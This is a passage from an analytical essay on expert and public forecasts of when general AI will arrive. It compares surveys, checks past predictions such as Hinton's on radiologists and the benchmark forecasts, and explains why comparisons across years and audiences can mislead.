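where *s* is the chance that scaling alone will produce it by then, and *n* is the chance that, if scaling fails, someone will find and develop whatever is missing in time. Suppose two researchers both put *s* at 20% for 2035, so that both would answer "unlikely". If one of them thinks *n* is 60%, she gives general AI a 68% chance by 2035. If the other thinks *n* is 5%, he gives it 24%.

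Demis Hassabis and Brooks are a real example. They name nearly the same missing abilities, but Brooks expects them to take much longer.

The AI Impacts survey of December 2024 points to the same conclusion. Its respondents came from a population that overlaps with AAAI's and answered at about the same time. They gave even odds that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that outdo people at every task, would exist by 2042. If the two samples held similar views, researchers as a group made this forecast while doubting current methods.

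It is also unclear what counts as a current approach. AAAI's chapter on reasoning mentions "large reasoning models", which work through a problem before answering, as one line of research that addresses the weaknesses of language models. Two respondents could expect the same systems in the same year but disagree about whether scaling is likely to succeed, because only one of them counts these models as a current approach.

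The reasoning chapter also reports opinions on symbolic AI, the older kind of program that follows explicit rules and logic. About 62% of respondents thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning needs, and a quarter put the share at 75% or more. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* summarised the members' view as a call for "a heavy dose" of older AI.

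Such percentages are hard to interpret. When a language model solves an equation by writing and running a short program, the model is a neural network and the program is symbolic, but there is no agreed way to measure how much each contributed. The answers also don't imply that general AI is far off. Symbolic methods have existed since the 1950s, so someone who thinks general AI needs both kinds of method may expect engineers to combine them quickly.

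### A survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of other threats to humanity's survival, asked attendees when general AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Fifty-nine people agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median answer was 2033, with the middle half between 2031 and 2036 and the full range from 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight of them also gave a year for a 25% chance, and the median was 2030.

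The organisers defined general AI as one or more systems that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. They took the rest of the definition almost word for word from AI Impacts' question on full automation of labor (FAOL).

| Group | Event | Even-odds date | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of roles | 2033 | 7 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every task (HLMI) | 2042 | 18 |
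| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation (FAOL) | 2098 | 74 |

The researchers' dates, from Portfolio, are combined forecasts, while the leaders' date is the median of individual answers. The leaders' date is more comparable to the answers from the group in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who, like the safety leaders, had to name a year for full automation of labor (FAOL). That group's median answer was 70 years, ten times the leaders' median.

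Part of that gap comes from the remaining 10% of roles, because FAOL covers every occupation while the leaders could leave out the hardest jobs. The effect could be large, since the researchers in 2023 expected machines to master some common jobs, such as retail sales, long before FAOL.

The leaders expected physical work to cause little delay, and the definition doesn't explain why. Several said they would have given earlier dates for purely intellectual work, but one put the difference at only one to three years. Brooks expects robot hands in everyday use to remain far worse than human hands until at least 2036, three years after the leaders' median date for automating more than 90% of roles.

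Selection probably explains much of the rest. Someone who thinks general AI is a century away has little reason to make AI safety a career, and is unlikely to become one of the field's leaders. Critics who work on AI safety also objected that the organisers had mainly invited people from one school of thought, which one critic guessed represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. The organisers accepted that the group was selective but said its members still disagreed widely.

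The leaders disagreed about dates much less than AI researchers do. Half of the leaders' even-odds dates fell within about five years of each other, while the middle half of the dates in Adamczewski's analysis of the 2023 AI Impacts survey covered more than fifty years. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if the leaders had reached their views separately, but many of them know each other and read the same arguments.

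Leaders who expected general AI sooner also tended to see a higher risk of human extinction or permanent loss of control, but the correlation was weak (−0.25). It might be stronger in a more varied group, because a meeting about existential risk attracts few people who expect general AI late and consider it harmless.

### The Cybernews poll

From 1 to 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had published or contributed to papers on AI and machine learning. It defined general AI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was originally trained for. The percentages below come from *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, and the numbers of people are calculated from them.

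| When general AI will exist | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| It already does | 22.3% | 23 |
| Within two years | 24.3% | 25 |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | 20 |
| Never | 3.9% | 4 |
| Later, or no date given | 30.1% | 31 |

A majority of respondents, 52.4%, said reaching general AI would take a fundamental breakthrough, while 19.4% thought current methods were enough and 26.2% thought they might be.

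Of the 103 people in the group, 23 said general AI exists and 54 said it still needs a breakthrough. Those answers total only 77, so they could all have come from different people, and nobody need have contradicted themselves.

The definition is loose enough to allow this disagreement. In 2026, a chatbot could translate a contract, write software and explain a medical report. Some people would call that a wide range of tasks, while others would point to jobs it still did badly. The condition about unfamiliar tasks is also hard to apply, because companies train their models on so much text that few intellectual tasks are clearly unlike anything in the training data. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that breadth was enough, and the 23 may have agreed with them.

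However, at least 19 of the 103 respondents combined an early date with doubts about current methods. Sixty-eight said general AI already existed or would exist within five years, and 54 said it needed a breakthrough, which makes 122 answers from 103 people. If nobody who thought general AI already existed also said it needed a breakthrough, then at least 19 people expected both the breakthrough and general AI within five years. AAAI's 76% could include many people with the same view.

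The poll is too small to measure how common these opinions are. Even if Cybernews had drawn its 103 respondents at random from all AI researchers, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points for the 22.3% and 10 for the 52.4%. The true share who think a breakthrough is necessary could then be from about 43% to 62%, so it may not be a majority.

A few unusual answers can also noticeably change the results. About six people, or 5.9%, said that superintelligence already existed, although Cybernews defined it as AI that considerably outperforms the best human experts in many intellectual fields. They may have known of systems they thought were that capable, or read the question loosely.

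The Cybernews poll's sample was not random either. Respondents took part online and could qualify with papers that had not passed peer review, unlike in the AI Impacts surveys. The poll also took place during a period of unusual alarm about AI. Portfolio wrote that month, admitting to a little exaggeration, that hardly a day had passed in recent weeks without a warning from an industry expert. People who thought AI was advancing very fast, or who were tired of hearing that it was, may have been more eager to reply.

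At least four respondents also thought that AI could improve itself without being general. When asked about AI that helps to build better versions of itself with little human involvement, 27 people (26.2%) said that it already existed, four more than said the same of general AI. Only 2.9% thought that self-improving AI would never exist.

### Experts and the public

Comparisons between experts and the public are easier to interpret when both groups forecast the same measurable event, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question about eight-hour software tasks in METR's tests. The public's date for a 50% chance was 2037, compared with 2030 for the experts and 2028 for the superforecasters.

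Those dates imply very different rates of progress. When the panel answered in spring 2026, METR's estimate for one model was already 3.1 hours. It would have to double about 1.4 times to reach eight hours, since log₂(8/3.1) ≈ 1.4. The superforecasters' date implies about a year and a half per doubling, the experts' date about three years, and the public's date about eight.

Many members of the public had probably never heard of METR, so their answers may reflect a general sense of how fast technology changes more than a judgement about these tests. But knowledge of AI doesn't explain the whole pattern. Superforecasters usually have no special expertise in AI, yet they gave an earlier date than the experts, perhaps because they relied more on the published measurements.

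The public's date for the software milestone is also weak evidence of when they expect general AI, because a program could complete a full day's programming work and still be unable to do most other jobs. The experts expected the software milestone by about 2030, but their median date for general AI was 2050, even assuming it arrives this century.

| Audience | Date | Question | Respondents | Main result |
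|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts | December 2024 | When will machines outdo people at every task, or in every occupation? | 1,580 in the whole survey | 50% chance by 2042 for tasks and 2098 for occupations |
| AAAI community | Published March 2025 | Will scaling up current approaches produce general AI? | 475 in the whole survey, possibly fewer on this question | 76% said "unlikely" or "very unlikely" |
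| AI safety leaders | February 2026 | When will AI be able to automate more than 90% of roles? | 59 | Median even-odds date of 2033 |
| The public, Forecasting Research Institute | Spring 2026 | When will AI succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks? | About 1,400 in the group | Median even-odds date of 2037, against 2030 for experts |
| AI researchers, Cybernews | October 2026 | When will general AI exist, and does it need a breakthrough? | 103 | 22.3% said it already exists; 52.4% said it needs a breakthrough |

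## How the forecasts that can be checked have turned out

Nobody can yet check a forecast that gives general AI even odds by 2047. But people have been predicting human-level AI since the 1950s, and some of the dates they gave have passed. Researchers and forecasters have also made predictions about narrower achievements, such as reading X-rays or winning a medal in mathematics. The dates they predicted for robots, cars and hospital jobs have mostly been too early, while several of those for mathematics and programming have been too late.

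### Predictions made before 2012

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said in a 1957 talk that "there are now in the world machines that think, that learn, and that create", according to Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* He also expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty.

Armstrong and Sotala looked for a pattern in such predictions in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Their database contained 257 statements about the future of AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each date to a single year, using the midpoint when someone gave a range.

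| Group, as labelled in the paper | Predictions | 16 to 25 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 62 | 21 (34%) |
| Non-experts | 33 | 13 (39%) |

Fifteen predictions had already failed, and the predicted waits for AI were similar to those in the other predictions. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there was no sign that experts knew more than non-experts. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, and rejected it, since only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

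Even if the data are accurate, the comparison shows only that experts and non-experts predicted similar waiting times, not that they were equally inaccurate, since most of the predicted dates were still in the future.

The spreadsheet also had no column for expertise. According to AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong and Sotala had misread a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. "Expert authority" in that column seems to have meant that someone relied on an expert's unexplained judgement, which could be their own. Rodney Brooks and four others therefore appeared in both groups. Both authors agreed that this was a mistake, and Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the person's field:

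| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The habit of predicting AI in about twenty years still appears after the correction, though it is weaker among other AI researchers. The claim that experts and non-experts give the same answers no longer holds.

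AI Impacts later removed duplicates, survey results and other unsuitable entries, and added some missing predictions, which left 65. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, all six predictions from before 1980 have waiting times below the overall median of 30 years. If early and late forecasters were equally optimistic, the chance of that would be (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The founders' generation does seem to have been unusually hopeful, at least in public. But the original data left out statements that AI would not arrive before some date (AI Impacts, 2015), so some sceptics are missing.

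Donald Michie's poll from the early 1970s suggests that ordinary computer scientists were more cautious than Simon. Their median forecast for when computers would reach adult human intelligence was fifty years, the third longest wait among the eleven surveys that AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* compares. The median is rough because the form apparently offered nothing between twenty and fifty years. Even that forecast was probably too early. It pointed to the early 2020s, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, but few people would say that ChatGPT had adult human intelligence.

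### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that Hinton was on stage with the researchers Yoshua Bengio and Rich Sutton, and that nobody objected. Gans separates Hinton's forecast from his advice, which could be bad even if the forecast was right.

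The advice was bad. *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites an economist who said the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years. The country has a shortage of them, and their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025. *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business) reports that the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016.

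Whether AI reads scans better than radiologists is harder to settle. *Radiology's Last Exam*, a test from September 2025, used 50 difficult cases:

| Who read the scans | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Board-certified radiologists | 83% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro, a later Google model | 57% |
| GPT-5 | 30% |

GPT-5's score comes from *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) and Gemini's from its update, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Other reports give Gemini 51%, but either score is much higher than GPT-5's. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that in a 2026 version with 200 cases, many models gave wrong diagnoses with full confidence even though they could answer "I don't know".

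But these were general-purpose chatbots, and hospitals use specialised programs. El Espectador's *La IA no sustituirá a los radiólogos, pero cambiará drásticamente su trabajo* says that some specialised tools read certain images as well as qualified radiologists, and occasionally better. It puts human error in diagnostic imaging at about 3 to 5%, whereas radiologists got 17% of the difficult cases wrong, so a tool could match them on routine scans and still fail the harder test. Hinton's five-year date was too early. By the ten-year limit, he was right about some kinds of image but not about interpretation as a whole.

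Hinton called the forecast "way early" in June 2026. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) transcribes his two explanations. He said that cheaper readings led hospitals to order more scans, which kept radiologists busy, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who "didn't particularly like people" and spent all his time interpreting scans. Most radiologists also consult other doctors and monitor patients, and some perform procedures. Another obstacle is that American public health insurance pays for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading.

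Hinton's mistake matters for general AI because he drew a conclusion about an occupation from one of its tasks. AI Impacts' respondents may have had the difference between tasks and occupations in mind when they predicted that full automation of labor (FAOL) would come so much later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Hinton's forecasts about AI becoming smarter than people concern ability rather than employment, so the growth in radiologists' jobs is only indirect evidence against them. His overconfidence about when machines would be able to do the task is more relevant.

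### Eight tasks from the 2023 survey

The table below compares eight of the 39 narrow tasks in AI Impacts' 2023 survey with events up to late 2026. Grace and colleagues print the full wording, from which the quotations come. The third column is a rough calculation that assumes the same chance of success every year. If a task had even odds after *m* years, its chance of being feasible after three years is

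1 − 2^(−3/m).

| Task | Even odds by | Implied chance by late 2026 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "build a website from scratch that can handle payment processing" | 2028 | 34% | Met |
| "download and finetune an existing open source LLM" | 2028 | 34% | Met |
| Produce a song "indistinguishable from a new song by a particular artist" | 2028 | 34% | Disputed |
| Take a published machine-learning study and "replicate the study without more input from humans" | 2035 | 16% | Disputed |
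| "physically install the electrical wiring in a new home" | 2040 | 12% | Unmet |
| Do a study and write a paper "that could be accepted at a leading machine learning conference" | 2042 | 10% | Disputed |
| "Routinely and autonomously prove mathematical theorems that are publishable in top mathematics journals today" | 2045 | 9% | Disputed |
| Pick a long-standing open problem in mathematics from a list and "solve one without more input from humans" | 2050 | 7% | Disputed |

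The two software tasks are the easiest to judge. Commercial coding tools can build a working website from a written description and connect it to a payment company such as Stripe. The other task is to fine-tune a model, which means training an existing model a little further, after a one-sentence instruction. This takes a fairly short program, and the task as worded requires only some improvement on one chosen test. Models that complete programming jobs lasting hours can do both tasks, although a customer would still be wise to have someone check the website's security.

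Music generators can produce complete songs, and in a 2025 survey by the streaming service Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 97% of respondents failed to tell AI-generated tracks from human ones. But the task's example sets a harder test, because experienced listeners must mistake the song for new work by a particular star such as Taylor Swift. Copyright gives companies a good reason not to release such a song even if they could make one.

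In research, the hard part for AI is working without help on whatever study or question a person supplies. The best model in PaperBench, a test OpenAI published in April 2025, completed about 21% of the work needed to replicate 20 papers, but much stronger models have appeared since. In 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI submitted three papers written by its software to a workshop at ICLR, a leading conference. Reviewers accepted one, which the company then withdrew as planned. Workshops have lower standards than the main conference, and one acceptance out of three is little evidence that the software could handle any research question it was given.

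The forecasts about mathematics may turn out to be the furthest off. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that an unreleased model had produced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. In October it published hundreds of manuscripts by the same model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even when a proof is in Lean, independent mathematicians have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the theorem is interesting enough for a top journal. Until they do, the claims remain unverified. The Clay Mathematics Institute waits at least two years after a solution appears in a journal before considering it for a Millennium Prize.

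If the forecasts were right and the simple curve is a fair guide, about one and a half of these eight tasks should be feasible by now. Two clearly are, so on a strict count the researchers did well. If all five disputed tasks also count, the total is seven and the researchers were much too cautious. The survey's definition of "feasible" makes it harder to resolve which count is right, because it can include tasks that no laboratory has tried. Eight selected tasks are also a small sample, and one advance in language models could make several of them feasible at once.

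### Olympiad gold and other near-term forecasts

The 2022 persuasion tournament gives a clearer result because the organisers set the conditions in advance. The Forecasting Research Institute later compared the outcomes with the probabilities participants had given them:

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
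| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six Olympiad problems in July 2025, enough for gold. Events that a well-calibrated forecaster rates at 2.3% should happen about once in 43 tries. All four outcomes surprised the superforecasters more than the experts, which suggests that knowledge of the field helped here. However, the four outcomes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to be wrong about all of them.

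The institute's current panel has also underestimated progress. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test built from hard programming-contest problems, the median expert predicted that the best score in 2026 would be 14%, but a model scored 33%.

The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours for software tasks at 80% reliability also looks too low, though the year is not over. METR had already estimated 3.1 hours, and going from 3.1 to 3.4 is only log₂(3.4/3.1) ≈ 0.13 of a doubling. Even if the length of task AI can complete doubled only once a year, that increase would take about seven weeks. The experts were in effect predicting that progress would almost stop, although METR's estimates are imprecise.

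### Forecasts that proved too early

Forecasters have made the opposite mistake about machines that move around in the world, expecting them too soon. Ford announced in 2016 that it would have driverless cars without steering wheels in commercial service by 2021. It closed its main self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Most of the driving forecasts that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected were also too early.

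Respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey were similarly too optimistic about one task and too cautious about another. They gave a machine even odds of folding laundry as well as a shop employee within about six years, but respondents to the 2023 survey still placed that task in the future. The 2016 group expected a machine to take about ten years to write a high-school history essay that would earn high marks, but ChatGPT could do a fair job of it after six or seven.

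One reason is that a company can copy millions of essays from the internet, but it has to collect most of its data on driving and folding laundry by running machines in the real world.

### Errors on benchmarks and errors about general AI

People who predicted that progress in mathematics and programming would come later than it did may also be predicting general AI too late. This inference is strongest for definitions of general AI that cover only desk work. If a forecaster expected a good programming assistant in 2035 and one arrived in 2025, later steps that depend on programming should probably also come sooner than that person expected.

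The inference is much weaker for HLMI, which covers every task. If Tᵢ is the year in which machines master task *i*, the date of HLMI is

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

HLMI therefore arrives only when machines can do the last remaining task. Suppose a researcher expects machines to prove publishable theorems in 2045 and wire houses in 2040, and for simplicity these are the last two tasks. She should expect HLMI in 2045. If machines can prove the theorems in 2030 but can't wire houses until 2050, her forecast was 15 years too late for mathematics and five years too early for HLMI.

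Benchmarks also tend to exaggerate progress, because AI companies work directly on raising well-known scores and test questions sometimes appear in training data. Sarma and colleagues note that models often reach the top of a leading benchmark within two years of its release. Radiology shows the gap between exams and practice. *Radiology's Last Exam* cites a study in which an OpenAI model matched expert radiologists on exam-style questions with a score of 59%, but a newer model scored only 30% on the paper's own difficult cases.

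Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress that comes from steady effort, which they call "grind", from progress that needs a new idea. People are fairly good at forecasting the first kind and poor at forecasting the second. Benchmark scores have mostly risen through steady effort, so a forecaster could learn from past mistakes and extend the trend more accurately. That would help forecast the date of general AI only if no major new idea is needed, and Hinton and LeCun disagree about whether one is.

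The Forecasting Research Institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on near-term questions and their views on long-term risks. This finding concerns risks rather than dates, but it does not support the idea that a good record over three years shows whose forecasts for 2050 to trust.

There is still little direct evidence of how accurate forecasts of general AI are. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave it a 10% chance by 2022, and AI Impacts' 2016 respondents gave their harder version a 10% chance by 2025. Neither had arrived by its date, which would happen nine times out of ten if the forecasts were sound. The 10% date from the 2023 survey is 2027, and if general AI hasn't arrived by then, that will be equally weak evidence. General AI can arrive for the first time only once, so even thousands of forecasts of that date will eventually be checked against a single outcome.

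## Comparing judgements across years and audiences

The main forecasts of general AI have not yet come true or failed, so people compare an interview with a survey, or one year's survey with the next. They can wrongly conclude that experts agree or have changed their minds if the two forecasts differ in the event predicted, the probability attached to it, the conditions assumed, the people asked, the form of the question, the averaging method or the date of the answers.

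### Seven things that should match

The two forecasts in each pair below differ in at least one respect besides their results, so the gap between them may not reflect a disagreement or a change of opinion.

| What should match | Misleading comparison | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 2040–2050 in Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2061 in AI Impacts' 2016 survey | Most professions at a typical person's level, against every task, better and more cheaply |
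| Probability | Legg's 2028, Bengio's 2043 | A 50% date, against the far end of a 95% range |
| Conditions | 2047 for all tasks (HLMI), 2116 for all occupations (FAOL) | Only the HLMI question assumed that science would continue undisrupted |
| People | 2098 from AI researchers, 2033 from AI safety leaders | The leaders had made the dangers of AI their career |
| Question form | 2040 and 2057, both for HLMI in 2023 | Some respondents named a year, others a probability |
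| Averaging | 2040 and 2081, both from Müller and Bostrom's poll | Median, against mean |
| Date of answers | The 2030s from prediction markets and 2047 from a survey, together in Sarma and colleagues' review of early 2026 | The survey's respondents had answered in October 2023 |

The wrong pairing can even reverse the direction of a change. Grace (2022), in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, gave separate preliminary figures for the two question forms. These are the years until a 50% chance of HLMI, with the 2023 figures beside them:

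| Respondents asked for | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 29 | 17 | −12 |
| A probability | 46 | 34 | −12 |

The remaining time fell by 12 years in both rows between 2022 and 2023, from 46 to 34 in one and from 29 to 17 in the other. Comparing across rows would give the wrong change. Researchers would seem to have become more cautious if 29 were compared with 34, and comparing 46 with 17 would give a fall of 29 years, more than double the real one.

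Comparing a mean with a median can also mislead. In the 2024 survey, according to Portfolio, researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at a mean of 18.3%. Comparing that with the 2023 median of 5% suggests that the estimate nearly quadrupled, but the median only doubled.

Some comparisons across audiences are sound. The Forecasting Research Institute puts the same questions to experts and to members of the public, and Portfolio reports that the public expected less progress in 71% of the forecasts. For example, the experts thought generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median was 10%. Since both groups were asked about the same event and year, most of that difference probably comes from differences between the groups themselves.

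Forecasts can differ widely even when they share a definition and a deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used the same ones as the judges of the essay contest they entered, but their probability was at least 25 times lower. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when general AI will arrive.

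### Calendar dates and remaining time

Between 2016 and 2022, the time remaining until AI Impacts' even-odds date for HLMI fell from 45 years to about 38, although the date itself moved only from 2061 to 2060. Comparing only the dates can make it seem that six years of progress hardly affected researchers' opinions.

If someone answers "45 years" in every survey, their even-odds date gets one year later each year, from 2061 in 2016 to 2067 in 2022. The fourth column below shows what the date would have been if the number of years remaining had not changed since the previous survey.

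| Survey | Even-odds date | Years away | Date with unchanged remaining time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – | – |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 | 2067 | 7 years |
| October 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2061 | 14 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2048 | 6 years |

The forecast date barely moved before 2022, so the forecast wait fell by about seven years. When the results came out, Grace described the fall as about eight years, because AI Impacts' first analysis gave a date of 2059, which was 37 years away.

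Portfolio sums up the whole series as a drop from 45 years to 18. Eight years of that 27-year drop are the time that passed between the first survey and the last, and the other 19 come from the forecast date moving earlier.

Constant remaining time is the right baseline for a forecaster who thinks HLMI is equally likely to arrive in any year, because a year without it doesn't change the chance that it arrives in the next. But most people expect the chance to be low at first and to rise later. A few years without HLMI shouldn't surprise them, and their estimate of the remaining time should shrink a little even if they learn nothing new.

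The 2016 forecast can be adjusted for the years that passed without HLMI. It gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, so perhaps 6 or 7% of the probability lay on dates before the summer of 2022. With that portion removed, the even-odds date moves to where the original curve reached about 53%. That was 2064 or 2065, if the curve rose by roughly one percentage point a year around 2061. On this baseline, the 2022 respondents were four or five years more optimistic than those of 2016, rather than seven.

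The answers about occupations moved in the opposite direction. FAOL was forecast to be 120 years away in the 2016 survey and 142 years away in 2022, so the predicted date moved later and the remaining time grew. The evidence that researchers had become more optimistic before ChatGPT therefore comes from only one of the two questions. After 2022, the remaining time fell on both.

### Hinton's 20 years and the survey's 2047

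In March 2023 Geoffrey Hinton said that general-purpose AI might arrive within 20 years, or by 2043. Seven months later, respondents to AI Impacts' survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The dates are only four years apart, so the two forecasts seem to support each other.

However, 2043 is the latest year in Hinton's range, while 2047 is the year by which the survey's curve gives HLMI a 50% chance. Hinton gave no probability, so his 50% date could have been as early as 2029 or later than 2150. The survey's curve gives HLMI a chance of very roughly 45% by 2043, and Hinton's "may be" fits that figure as well as almost any other.

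Hinton also left "general purpose AI" undefined. Suppose one researcher takes it to mean a program that can do all desk work, which she expects in 2035. She expects HLMI, which also includes physical jobs such as wiring houses, in 2047, the same year as the survey's forecast. She would tell an interviewer that general purpose AI was 12 years away. A colleague who uses the same definition but expects the desk-work program in 2043 and HLMI in 2070 could repeat Hinton's words, with a date for HLMI 23 years later than the survey's.

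Hinton's Romanes Lecture of 2024 makes a better comparison because it also gives an even-odds date, 2044, three years before the survey's. However, the two forecasts concern different events, and Hinton, unlike the survey, did not tell his audience to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

The two opinions were not independent either. Hinton had been warning about AI in the press for months before the survey, and some respondents had presumably read what he said. Sarma and colleagues argue that the move towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across several independent methods, but this holds only to the extent that the methods are independent. In the 2022 persuasion tournament, teams cited both Metaculus and the AI Impacts survey as reasons for their own dates.

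### The survey's 2042 and the panel's 2050

In December 2024, AI Impacts' respondents gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving by 2042. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave 2050 for general AI. The eight-year difference does not establish that experts had become more cautious, because the two surveys asked different groups about different milestones.

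| | AI Impacts, 2042 | Forecasting Research Institute, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in mainly non-physical occupations, at up to five times the cost |
| Probability | 50% | 40% overall |
| Condition | Science continues undisrupted | General AI arrives before 2100 |
| People | Authors at six AI venues | AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry |
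| Question | Some respondents name a year, others a probability | The year in which most of the panel would agree that general AI exists |
| Combined forecast | One curve from all respondents | Median of individual answers |
| Answers given | December 2024 | April and May 2026 |

Correcting for these differences does not simply close the gap. Without the condition about 2100, the panel's even-odds date is around 2057, and the gap is 15 years. The panel's event also looks easier, since it requires no robots and allows higher costs, so one would expect an earlier date.

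Averaging probably explains little of the gap, since Adamczewski found that for 2023 the mean and the median gave similar dates for a 50% chance of HLMI. Requiring most of the panel to agree could add some years if recognition comes late. The rest of the gap could come from who is on the panel, since economists and policy researchers may expect slower progress than people who publish at machine-learning conferences.

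None of this shows a change over time. The panel has no earlier date for the same question, and AI Impacts has published no answers from after December 2024. Using the 2024 survey's other result, which put FAOL at 2098, would even suggest the opposite conclusion, that experts had become 48 years more optimistic by 2026.

The best evidence of how the panel's views are changing comes from its question about how important AI will be by 2040, which the same people answered in 2025 and 2026. The experts' average rose slightly. To find out whether the panel is more cautious than AI Impacts' respondents, the institute could ask the panel the HLMI question word for word.

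### Three reasons why a group's average moves

A group's average estimate can change because people change their minds, because different people answer, or because "AGI" comes to mean something else. All three can produce the same result in a hypothetical survey where respondents estimate the chance of AGI by 2045. In the first round, 40% of respondents are enthusiasts and 60% are sceptics.

| | Enthusiasts | Sceptics | Average |
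|---|---|---|---|
| First survey | 40% of respondents, who say 80% | 60% of respondents, who say 30% | 50% |
| People change their minds | 40%, who say 90% | 60%, who say 40% | 60% |
| Different people answer | 60%, who say 80% | 40%, who say 30% | 60% |
| "AGI" means something easier | 40%, who say 90% | 60%, who say 40% | 60% |

In the last row, the probability that respondents give to "AGI" by 2045 rises by 10 percentage points because they have started to use the term for a less capable system, not because they expect any particular machine sooner.

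Repeated surveys of new samples cannot show whether average opinion shifted because people changed their minds or because different people answered, since they don't record what each person thought before. This would be true even if everyone responded. Students enter the field and older researchers leave it, so the average opinion of everyone who publishes at a conference can change even if no individual changes their mind.

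Katja Grace argues in AI Impacts' FAQ that asking almost identical questions lets the team report changes over time accurately. She is right about the size of a change, provided the same sorts of people reply, but asking the same questions isn't enough to identify its cause. The respondents in 2023 and 2024 were partly different people, although the full title of the 2024 results ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that one group revised its opinion.

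The most direct evidence of whether experts have changed their minds comes from asking the same people again, as the Forecasting Research Institute does. The analysis has to exclude anyone who answered only once, because dropouts would otherwise distort the result. For individual scientists, dated predictions serve the same purpose. Shane Legg and Rodney Brooks published theirs years before ChatGPT, but Hinton's earlier forecast is known mostly from his own recollections.

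AI Impacts surveyed mostly different people each time, but it may have unintentionally surveyed a small group more than once. Grace assumes in the FAQ that some respondents remember taking an earlier survey. If the organisers can match these respondents' answers across surveys, they could check whether their views changed.

The group would be small. Suppose that 150 people answered in both 2022 and 2023, that 60% of them got the HLMI question each time, and that half of those got the same question form twice. The number of comparable pairs would be

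150 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 27.

Twenty-seven people are too few to estimate a date, but enough to detect a common direction of change. If each person were equally likely to move their date estimate earlier or later, at least 20 of the 27 would move it earlier in only about one survey in a hundred.

Experts' predictions can shift because the meaning of a word has changed. A panel survey, which questions the same people each time, cannot rule this out, because a person can use a word differently from one year to the next. In each survey, the organisers could ask a random half of the respondents about "AGI" and the other half about a fully described system. If only the first group's predicted dates moved between surveys, the likely cause would be a change in what respondents meant by "AGI".

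AI Impacts reduces the problem of shifting definitions by printing the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) in each survey, though respondents may still interpret "every task" differently. Interviews offer much less protection. Legg, for example, now gives even odds of "minimal AGI" by 2028, whereas he once wrote of "human level AGI". Playtech reports that 22.3% of respondents to the Cybernews poll of October 2026 said general AI already existed. Comparing their answers with forecasts from 2016 would require knowing whether researchers in 2016 would have called the same systems general AI.

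### Which opinions and dates reach the public

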